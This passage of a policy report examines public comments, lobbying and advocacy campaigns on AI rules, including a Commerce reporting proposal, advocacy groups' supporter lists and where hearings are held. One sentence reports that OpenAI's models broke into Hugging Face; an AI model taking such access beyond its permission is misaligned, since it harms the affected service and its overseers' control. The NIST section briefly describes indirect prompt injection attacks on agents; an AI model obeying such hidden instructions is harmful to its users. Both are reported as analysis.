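The true ratio for government bodies' research citations could be anywhere from about 2 to 14, and chance could explain why universities and government bodies cite more law than businesses do. The regression on types of evidence covers only 26 dockets, perhaps because the exclusions left nothing in the others. Still, universities clearly cite far more research than businesses. Trade associations cite law at about three times the rate of the firms they often represent, but cite research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave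 the legal case to their associations.

The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more than others, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry's submissions on public health. Self-citation was common, but 38 organisations, 5% of those examined, produced 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

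Tran and colleagues found that about 40% of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, although they write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The researchers treat this difference as a lead for further study, which seems right with so few cases.

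Preprints made up 42% of all commenters' citations to research articles, and no type of commenter cited them reliably more than another. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. The others may still be correct, and some were too recent to have gone through review. An agency that accepted only reviewed papers would miss much of the latest work on AI, but if it accepts preprints, its own staff have to judge their quality.

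### What citation counts leave out

A citation shows only that a commenter pointed to a source. The source may be wrong or irrelevant, or the commenter may have misread it. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, but they summarise an earlier study of tobacco regulation that found opponents of Food and Drug Administration rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. A simple count of citations gives such sources the same weight as a large independent trial.

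The count also misses evidence that has no source to cite, such as the engineer's statement that her team spent 60 hours on an incident report. Businesses probably have more of this first-hand information than anyone else, so their low citation rate may mean that they supply a different kind of evidence rather than less of it. Outsiders can rarely check this information, though, whereas officials can look up a cited paper and read its methods.

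Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers" because these organisations cite every type of evidence heavily. In the science policy scholar Roger Pielke's terms, an honest broker widens the range of options that officials consider, while an "issue advocate" narrows it. But an advocacy group can cite varied sources that all support the same conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options each comment endorsed. Testing the label would require reading the comments to see whether they discuss evidence against their own position.

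### Do companies control the evidence that agencies see?

Tran and colleagues also consider information capture, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's (2010) term for regulated companies gaining control over an agency's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they submit. Officials have to work through all of it, and few other groups have the resources to check it or reply. The researchers find little sign that comments alone have this effect for AI, since businesses cite fewer sources than other organisations do.

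This result counts against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm agencies with academic papers. But information capture depends partly on volume, which a regression comparing comments of equal length leaves out. By the researchers' estimates, a business comment of twice the typical length would have about 9.6 citations, the same as a university comment of typical length. Businesses were also the largest group, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, and the study counts their trade associations separately. A better test would add up everything that companies and their associations filed in each docket, including the appendices that the researchers removed.

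Comments are also only one of the ways industry can influence rules. Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on energy and environmental regulation in which organised interests filed massive comments that seemed designed to fill the record with material for later lawsuits. It also cites work documenting extensive influence by the same kinds of groups before the comment period starts. A company that has already helped to shape a proposal has little reason to fill its comment with evidence, and could simply write that it supports the rule. A comment with little evidence from a large company may therefore mean that the company has very little influence or a great deal.

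Comparing what companies requested with what the government later did doesn't settle whether their comments influenced policy. In early 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Just Security. The administration has since tried to limit those laws. But it may have wanted to do so anyway, and companies could have made the same case in private meetings. Internal drafts that changed after officials had read the comments would be much better evidence.

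### Do agencies change rules in response to comments?

Suppose several developers ask for 72 hours to report an incident instead of 24. The agency may write in the preamble to its final rule that it considered their comments and kept the 24-hour deadline because it needs early warnings. The preamble would then cite the developers' comments even though they did not change the deadline.

Agencies usually seem to cite comments without changing the binding text of their rules. Alexander Love (2026), whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no such change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they wanted, which makes sense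 because they have a legal duty to respond to significant comments.

An agency may consider a comment fairly and still reject it, since some requests are bad ideas. Nor does every change to a rule mean that a commenter's argument persuaded the agency. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to objections to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response, which fits Love's explanation.

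Studies disagree about whose comments influence rules. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) studied federal agency rules outside AI and found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Earlier research had found little evidence that business has disproportionate influence. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, based on a random sample of 182 rulemakings, found that community groups in polluted areas and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. These organisations' legal expertise may explain this, but they may also choose cases they expect to win.

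Agencies revise their proposals for many reasons, which is a problem for all of this research. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to measure how much EPA revises without comments. They divided rules into single obligations, such as one deadline or one monitoring duty, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others, most of which had drawn no comment. Crediting comments with every difference between a proposal and a final rule would therefore greatly overstate their effect.

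The remaining gap of 17.5 percentage points may not be due to comments either. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the gap shrank and could be due to chance. Controversial rules might both attract more comments and need more revision. There was no sign that EPA gave way to opposition, since it revised 62% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter. More than half of EPA comments consist entirely of attachments, and the researchers included only 1,634 of these, so some obligations that appeared to draw no comment may have had several detailed ones in the missing files.

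Balla and colleagues (2020) found that the same agency, EPA, does not generally respond to the information in mass comment campaigns, either in its procedures or in its final rules. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* quotes this finding and describes an apparent exception from health coverage. In 2022 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, set conditions for covering a new type of Alzheimer's treatment. Its draft excluded people with Down syndrome. Medicare removed the exclusion after receiving more than 1,000 comments from people who identified themselves as relatives or carers of someone with Down syndrome. The campaign sought a narrow change that officials could make without redesigning the policy. It is hard to tell whether they responded to the number of comments or to a good argument that a few comments could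 have made.

Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This finding is useful to people writing comments, but it is weaker evidence that such comments influence agencies, because few officials would tell a researcher that they paid more attention to powerful companies than to data.

### California's revisions to its frontier AI report

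In September 2024, California's governor asked three academic and policy leaders to recommend an approach to frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025 with an online feedback form and received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) then summarised the main criticisms and listed the changes to each section, although no law required this.

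Several changes closely match the feedback. Some commenters asked how new whistleblower protections would relate to existing ones, and the final version also discusses protecting people who are not employees. Others wanted disclosure rules to have a clear purpose, and the final version stresses that transparency is most valuable when someone can act on the information.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the revisions to feedback, further review and the pace of change in the field, without saying which of these led to which change. They also summarise the submissions without names, as their form had promised. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a change followed from one strong argument or from many requests, or whether companies got the changes they wanted more often than academics did. Bommasani and colleagues do say that they still disagreed with many of the criticisms.

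Commenters disagreed most clearly about thresholds based on computing power. Some considered them necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all accepted that they have serious flaws. The final report strengthened its criticism of them and advised against using training computation alone. It also warned against ordinary company-level measures that ignore how the AI industry works.

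Legislators followed only part of this advice. SB 53, which they passed later in 2025, combines its computing threshold with a second measure, but that measure is yearly revenue, which is an ordinary company-level measure. Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged that an exemption for small businesses might suit a law meant to encourage start-ups. Commenters who changed the report therefore affected the law indirectly at most.

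### NIST's request on securing AI agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment in early 2026 on how to secure AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive comments. File numbers in the docket run past 530, so their list probably leaves out most of the submissions. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as JPMorgan Chase, university researchers and California's privacy regulator.

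Engineers can check many of the claims in these comments. Many commenters worried about indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Two research organisations cited tests in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. If those results hold up, NIST should not rely on the model to refuse such instructions, and several commenters recommended a fixed control outside the model. Cognition AI has a commercial interest because it sells a coding agent, but its argument for running agents in virtual machines rests on the fact that containers, the lighter alternative, share the core of the host's operating system.

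Commercial interests show up more in the recommendations. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and several other companies promoted their own approaches. Wallsten and Lam think capture is unlikely for now because the companies work on many different parts of the technology and none is dominant. They worry more about the standard, since a company whose design NIST adopted would gain a lasting advantage over rivals that had to build around it. Only one commenter, an association of app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. Few of the others had reason to mention it, so a docket can contain a lot of technical expertise but little about harm to competition.

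NIST was still developing its guidance when Wallsten and Lam wrote in June. If it adopts the most common recommendation, to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, that will be weak evidence that the comments influenced it. NIST had asked in its request whether those frameworks needed extensions for agents, so it may well have favored that approach before anyone replied.

### The 2024 federal reporting proposal

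The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal is the closest the federal government has come to a notice-and-comment rule for frontier developers. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, how it protected its models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The company would have 30 days to answer. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report.

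BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, an average of at least 333 hours each. BIS had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so some companies knew how long similar questions had taken them to answer. Their records would have been strong evidence on whether the estimate was realistic, and BIS allowed commenters to mark business information as confidential.

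BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, half the recommended minimum. It particularly wanted comments on the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI had already set much of the rest.

Commenters disagreed about the proposed reporting requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports, set up a confidential channel for AI company workers and create a registry of computing hardware. Omaar (2024) questioned the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation. The trade associations CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024) also commented.

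To settle the dispute over timing, BIS would have had to weigh late information against extra work. With annual reports, a developer could plan, train and release a model before its next report was due. Quarterly reporting might take staff many hours just to confirm that little had changed, although the proposal did allow a simple notice when a company had nothing new to report.

BIS never gave a reasoned answer to the comments because Commerce never issued a final rule. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Donald Trump took office 101 days later and immediately revoked Biden's order, which had given the proposal its mandate and much of its content. The change of administration therefore explains the proposal's end far better than the comments, some of which had asked for more reporting.

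The new administration could still have written its own version of the rule, because the Defense Production Act, which gave BIS the power to collect the information, remained in force. Companies may have encouraged it not to, in conversations that would not appear in the docket. The comments may also have delayed the rule until it was too late, but 101 days was already a tight schedule for an agency that had to read the comments, revise the rule and send it to the White House for review.

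Commerce has since dropped another rule for reasons that seem to have little to do with public comments. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft of new controls on AI chip exports, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

The Chamber's question about quarterly reports is still open. After a year or two of quarterly risk summaries under the RAISE Act, New York officials should be able to see how much work the reports take and whether they reveal anything an annual report would have missed.

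## Who organises comments and letters on AI rules, and how?

The few companies that an AI rule would bind usually follow the proposal closely, while most of the people at risk never hear of it. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is still the usual starting point for studying who organises.

### Why companies organise more easily than the public

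Suppose a reporting rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each, and a $1 million campaign would cut the chance of its adoption by ten percentage points. The campaign would save each developer $2 million on average, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. Now suppose the rule is worth $330 million to the public, or about $1 to each American. The public has more than three times as much at stake as the companies, but no individual would gain enough to justify spending an afternoon writing a comment.

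In general, someone who considers only their own gain will pay for a campaign if:

s × V × d > c

Here V is what the outcome is worth to the whole group, s is one person's share of it, d is how much the campaign improves the chance of getting it, and c is the cost. In a large group s is tiny, and everyone gets the benefit whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Five companies can see which of them hasn't contributed, which is impossible for 330 million people. Olson concluded that large groups usually need compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive, such as the legal help a union gives its members.

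British records fit the theory. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, counts 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, based on government disclosures. Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory alone had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28. The writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, an AI safety campaign, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

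But people also act out of conviction, not just for private gain. In a British climate campaign that began in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and the country had a binding climate law within four years. A rich donor can also pay costs that no ordinary member would. Companies in a concentrated industry don't always want the same thing, either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American AI developers, have been linked to opposing campaigns.

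### How a contact list becomes letters, calls and testimony

Organisers usually start a campaign by collecting names, email addresses and postal addresses through adverts or petitions. They need the postal addresses to match each person with their legislator, because legislators care most about their own constituents. When a bill comes up, the organisers email everyone on the list and ask them to act.

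On the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* page, a visitor enters an address and ticks some topics, and the site finds the right offices, drafts a message the visitor can edit, and sends it. For phone calls, a campaign can hire a firm that rings supporters and connects them to a legislator's office. Winning Connections' *Recent Work* (2026) describes how the firm connected 17,000 constituents to 13 US Senate offices, about 1,300 calls per office, over a bill against unauthorised AI deepfakes. The firm credits the calls with helping to get the bill through committee, but it sells the service, and a committee vote has many causes.

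One organisation drafts a sign-on letter and asks others to add their names by a deadline, so most signatories are groups rather than individuals. For a hearing, organisers look for a supporter whose own experience is relevant to the bill, such as a parent whose child was harmed, and may help that person prepare.

Some experimental evidence suggests that contact from constituents changes votes. *Talking to Congress*, a guide for people who want to influence AI policy, cites a study that randomly selected which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents. Contact raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by 12%. A similar study in New Hampshire found a 20% increase. Members of Congress receive far more mail, so the effect on them could be smaller. Campaigns that change votes can also win support for bad bills.

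### Build American AI's supporter list

Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state rules, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Build American AI doesn't have to name its own donors.

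In February 2026 the group said it had more than 500,000 supporters, whom it called grassroots advocates. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that the group had built the list through online petitions and digital outreach and was aiming for a million by late May. The group told Axios that supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters, but the article does not give the number who had done so.

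Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated what the list cost, using data that Google and Meta publish on political adverts. By early March the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up, which had drawn 10 to 12 million views. If every supporter came through the adverts, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20, and about one view in every 20 to 24 produced a sign-up. The estimate is rough because it leaves out staff time and some people may have joined in other ways. Leading the Future's leaders later put the list at close to a million names, which would lower the cost per name unless the group had bought more adverts in the meantime.

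Each name costs about a dollar, so the size of the list depends a good deal on the budget. Build American AI had around $50 million in cash by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Another half a million names at the same price would cost about 1% of that, though the price would probably rise once the most willing people had signed.

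Transformer thinks that many of the supporters are real people. If so, a sign-up shows that someone liked an advert enough to enter their details. Some adverts asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" or to keep jobs at home. Others said that Congress must act now, or asked people to support President Trump's call for a national standard. A person who wanted Congress to pass strict safety rules could reasonably have signed up after seeing one of these. But the group's template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

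So the list is weak evidence of what its members think about any particular rule. If New York proposed to make developers report incidents within 24 hours, half a million sign-ups would not show how many members wanted 72 hours, or had heard of incident reports. Sending members a neutral summary of the proposal and asking for their views would be a better test. Letters they wrote themselves after reading it would also be much better evidence than their names on the list.

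Build American AI seems to be following the example of Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their positions on cryptocurrency, set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called Congress, and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Coinbase was also one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that had no formal connection to the nonprofit but often worked in line with it. People often credit the strategy to Chris Lehane, who now runs OpenAI's global affairs.

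According to Transformer, few of Stand With Crypto's members became effective organisers, but the operation changed how the debate looked. Politicians who might have ignored a few executives found it harder to dismiss "crypto voters", even though there was little evidence that many people voted on the issue. Axios repeats the industry's claim that it mobilised 52 million people in 2023. At the time, Coinbase was using the same number as its estimate of how many Americans owned cryptocurrency, which doesn't show that they campaigned for it.

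### Public First Action and Anthropic's money

Public First Action is the main rival to Leading the Future. It wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and companies to be required to tell the authorities about advanced models beforehand. It is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and it has several super PACs. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

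Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and that the group cannot use them to influence any election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither side disclosed this condition on the first gift until a reporter asked, although many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for campaign adverts. That mistake probably helped the group by making it seem to have more money for elections than it did.

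The condition may also matter less than it seems, because money for education frees other donations for elections. Tax rules are usually read as letting a nonprofit of this kind spend just under half its budget on elections, so a larger education budget can raise the amount it may spend on candidates.

Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet, just as Leading the Future's donors could gain from fewer rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

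Public First Action also pays to win people over. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). If the project produces a long list of conservative supporters, officials should ask the same questions about that list as about Build American AI's, including what the adverts said and how many people saw them and did nothing. So far, only Build American AI has been accused of paying social media influencers without disclosure, and the accusation comes from an opponent's press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

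### Sign-on letters about state AI laws

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, were circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, while still letting them regulate how companies deploy it. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter against the draft and gathered more than 130 signatures from unions, consumer groups, musicians' associations, parents' groups and others.

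The 130 signatures on Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) do not represent 130 separate assessments of the draft. The list includes three national unions alongside local branches of the same unions. It also includes the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate", probably because individual members or staff entered their workplace, not because the two chambers voted to sign. Over a dozen entries are bare web addresses or names that are hard to identify. None of this suggests bad faith, and most of the signatories are well-known organisations.

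The letter mainly argues that rules about deployment could not be cleanly separated from rules about development. For example, developers mostly prevent a model from helping with a bioweapon by training it not to. A state law against such help could therefore count as a rule about development, and companies could challenge it in court. Even a weak challenge might deter a state attorney general with a small budget. Legislators can test this argument by going through existing state laws and asking lawyers which ones the draft would block. The letter suggests some to start with, such as an Arkansas law requiring self-driving cars to be able to cross railway lines safely.

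Supporters of federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, had sent their own letter in January. It came from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, and the signatories included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and several technology policy groups. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* from Americans for Prosperity (2026) argues that a temporary federal framework would give companies clarity and consistency. Demand Progress replies in effect that state laws have never become a conflicting patchwork, because states have deliberately written similar ones. An example of two state laws that a company cannot obey at once would do more to settle this disagreement than more signatures on either letter.

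MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states also wrote to Congress against the draft. They know a lot about how state AI laws work, and they would have lost some of their power if the draft had passed.

### Message campaigns by AI safety groups

ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it believes such systems could cause human extinction. According to its own report (ControlAI, 2026), more than 30,000 people used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers up to January 2026, an average of about five each. Treating the number of messages as the number of participants would therefore overstate participation about fivefold.

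In Britain, ControlAI's face-to-face meetings with parliamentarians seem to have achieved much more than its subscribers' emails. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain, and lgonza reports that the British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. These persuaded an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Three ControlAI staff had recruited most of them in meetings, and nearly half of the parliamentarians they met who didn't already support the campaign signed afterwards.

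PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, works on a smaller scale. When it made its case for funding, it had spent about $600,000 since 2023 and had thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries. In PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer describes how members share sample emails and compare the replies, and how an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician. An international petition ahead of a 2026 summit in India had 1,000 signatures a few days before the summit began, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026). PauseAI's Australian branch recorded 70 emails to policymakers and 70 petition signatures in February 2026.

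These numbers are far smaller than Build American AI's list, but a person who emails a politician and then goes to a meeting has made more effort than someone who clicked on an advert, and has probably thought about the subject for longer. It is still hard to tell how much of an email is the sender's own work when a tool can draft it in under two minutes.

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's change of position

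Companies and AI workers wrote many letters in 2024 for and against SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the one the state later enacted. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter against the bill that more than 100 start-ups backed. OpenAI wrote that Congress should handle the subject instead. Anthropic first asked for amendments and, after legislators adopted several of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

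The signature counts were close to tied, so the letters' contents were more useful. Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their software. This was wrong, because the bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement. But the objection did concern a real clause, and legislators removed the perjury penalty in August. Some signatories of the employees' letter were publicly disagreeing with their own employers, so it is hard to attribute their view to company interest.

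Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. It is unknown which letters, if any, influenced him.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Fortune (2026) reports. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and announced the company's support for state legislation. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, which the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes as covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats. It had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV.

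OpenAI attributes its change of position to rapid progress in AI. Its own models had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, which gave it reason to show that it took safety seriously. Critics suspect that it wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. Officials can ask what has changed since OpenAI's earlier statements about the cost or difficulty of a requirement, without having to decide which motive was strongest. If the bill's text has changed, the old objection may be out of date. Otherwise, the company should be able to explain why a duty it once resisted is now workable.

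### Should officials discount organised comments?

The case for discounting these comments and letters is based on political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary people. The total includes donations from Anthropic, though the report presents all of it as an effort to elect candidates. The report also argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for, but they had not yet done so on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state regulation, and Congress dropped a similar provision that December.

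If officials ignored every organised comment, companies would lose very little, because they would still have lawyers to write detailed submissions and lobbyists to arrange meetings like those at the British technology department. But a warehouse worker whose union sent her a template may have no other way to take part. Olson's theory implies that most people in her position will say nothing unless somebody organises them, so ignoring organised comments would exclude the public more than the industry.

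An argument also does not become false because a campaign supplied it, and officials can check the Arkansas railway example whoever put it forward. The objection is much stronger when applied to the number of letters, since copies add no new argument. To judge how much support the copies show, an agency could ask the organiser how many people received the request and what they were told.

### Does a large volume of messages show public concern?

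Polls are a useful check because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 26% said about the right amount. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little", though the Republican majority was only 53%. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

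The volume of organised activity points the other way. Build American AI had at least 500,000 names on its list, while about 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools. That is a ratio of roughly 17 to 1 in favour of the group that wants lighter rules, though the two figures don't measure the same thing. A small minority of the public can also fill a long list. Even if all of Build American AI's supporters thought there was too much regulation, they would make up less than a fortieth of the roughly 21 million American adults who hold that view.

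Participation counts can also understate public concern about the risks of AI. ControlAI's 30,000 participants are about one in every 11,000 adults in the two countries. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. Most people with that worry have never written to a legislator about it. Their worry doesn't mean they support ControlAI's much more specific demands.

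Polls have weaknesses too, since people can easily agree to a safety measure when the question mentions no drawback. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) mentioned none when it found that 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. A 2025 Gallup survey, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), did mention a drawback, and 80% still wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. So the support probably isn't just due to questions that leave out drawbacks, though "more slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade.

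The choice of alternatives matters even more. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to required safety standards, but 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. An advocate could quote either result as the public's view of a ban.

The polls are even less help on whether federal law should override state law. Annenberg found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation. Build American AI could cite this to support a single national standard, but Demand Progress also wants a national law, as long as states can add to it. To find out which position people prefer, a pollster would have to ask whether states should be free to go further than federal law, and explain how each answer would affect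 existing state laws.

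## Does it matter where and how a hearing is held?

Speaking at a hearing usually takes more effort than sending a written comment. A person has to learn about it in time, register, travel and wait for a turn. Officials can make this easier or harder through their choice of city, building and time, so they influence who speaks even if they don't intend to. The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from hearings on housing and energy, because few frontier AI rules have had their own hearings.

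### How practical arrangements affect who speaks

In October 2017 EPA proposed to repeal the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule to limit carbon emissions from power plants. The agency held a hearing in Charleston, West Virginia, that November. In early 2018 it added sessions in Kansas City, San Francisco and Gillette, Wyoming, because many people had asked to speak in more than one place, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2018).

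EcoWatch's *EPA Holding Its Only Public Hearing on Clean Power Plan Repeal* reports that EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, said the agency was going to coal country to hear from "those most impacted" by the plan. Coal miners had a lot at stake and could easily reach the hearing in Charleston. People with asthma in other states also had a lot at stake, but they would have had to travel. For the original plan, EPA had held 11 listening sessions and then four hearings. A frontier AI rule would raise the same problem. Staff from several leading developers and many of the researchers who criticise them could walk to a hearing in San Francisco, but a nurse in Ohio would need a flight.

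EPA took testimony in Charleston from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a Tuesday and a Wednesday, according to its notice, *Repeal of Carbon Pollution Emission Guidelines for Existing Stationary Sources* (2017). A lobbyist can attend at those hours as part of the job, while a shop worker may lose a day's wages. The later sessions ran until 7:30 or 8 p.m. EPA's preliminary speaker list for San Francisco, *Proposed Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2018), suggests that the evening hours brought in different people. About 18% of the morning names have no organisation listed, compared with 39% of the 41 evening names. Three people from one school also signed up for the evening. The comparison is rough because a blank doesn't prove that someone came independently. One speaker appears twice, once with no affiliation and once with Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

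Registration for Charleston opened on the day EPA published the notice and closed eight days later, well before the hearing. People who monitor the Federal Register for work would have had no trouble registering in time, but most others would have had to learn about the hearing from the news or from a group that wanted them to speak. A short registration period therefore probably favours organised speakers. EPA set aside some time for people who hadn't registered, but few will drive for hours without knowing whether they can speak. It also offered a translator to anyone who asked for one when registering. The notice was in English, though, so people who needed a translator might never have learned of the offer.

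The Kansas City session was in a federal building. Visitors had to show valid identification, and those with driving licences from certain states needed a second document. No visitors could bring backpacks or hold demonstrations. San Francisco's session was in the main public library, which is much easier to enter. None of the notices listed a way to testify by phone or video.

EPA told speakers to plan for no more than five minutes, but in Charleston they got three, according to the Kentucky radio station WEKU (2017). With seven hours of testimony in a day, one room has time for 84 speakers at five minutes each or 140 at three minutes. But three minutes is only about 450 words, which is enough for a personal story or one clear objection and too little for a proper critique of a cost estimate. EPA also used three rooms in Charleston, according to DW's *Obama climate plan repeal sparks debate*,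 so nobody could hear all the testimony in person.

The order of speakers can matter too, since officials are less tired at the start and reporters may leave early. *Hundreds Gather To Debate The Clean Power Plan, Future Of Coal* (Wyoming Public Media, 2018) reports that Wyoming's governor and both of its US senators spoke first at the Gillette hearing, all in favour of repeal. *Midwest utilities quiet as EPA continues repeal efforts* (Tomich, 2018) reports that Missouri's environmental regulator spoke about six hours into the Kansas City session. Many state legislative committees hear invited witnesses first and give the public whatever time remains, which helps people the committee already knows. A legislator who leaves at lunchtime may hear only the invited witnesses, although the transcript will include everyone.

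### One proposal in four cities

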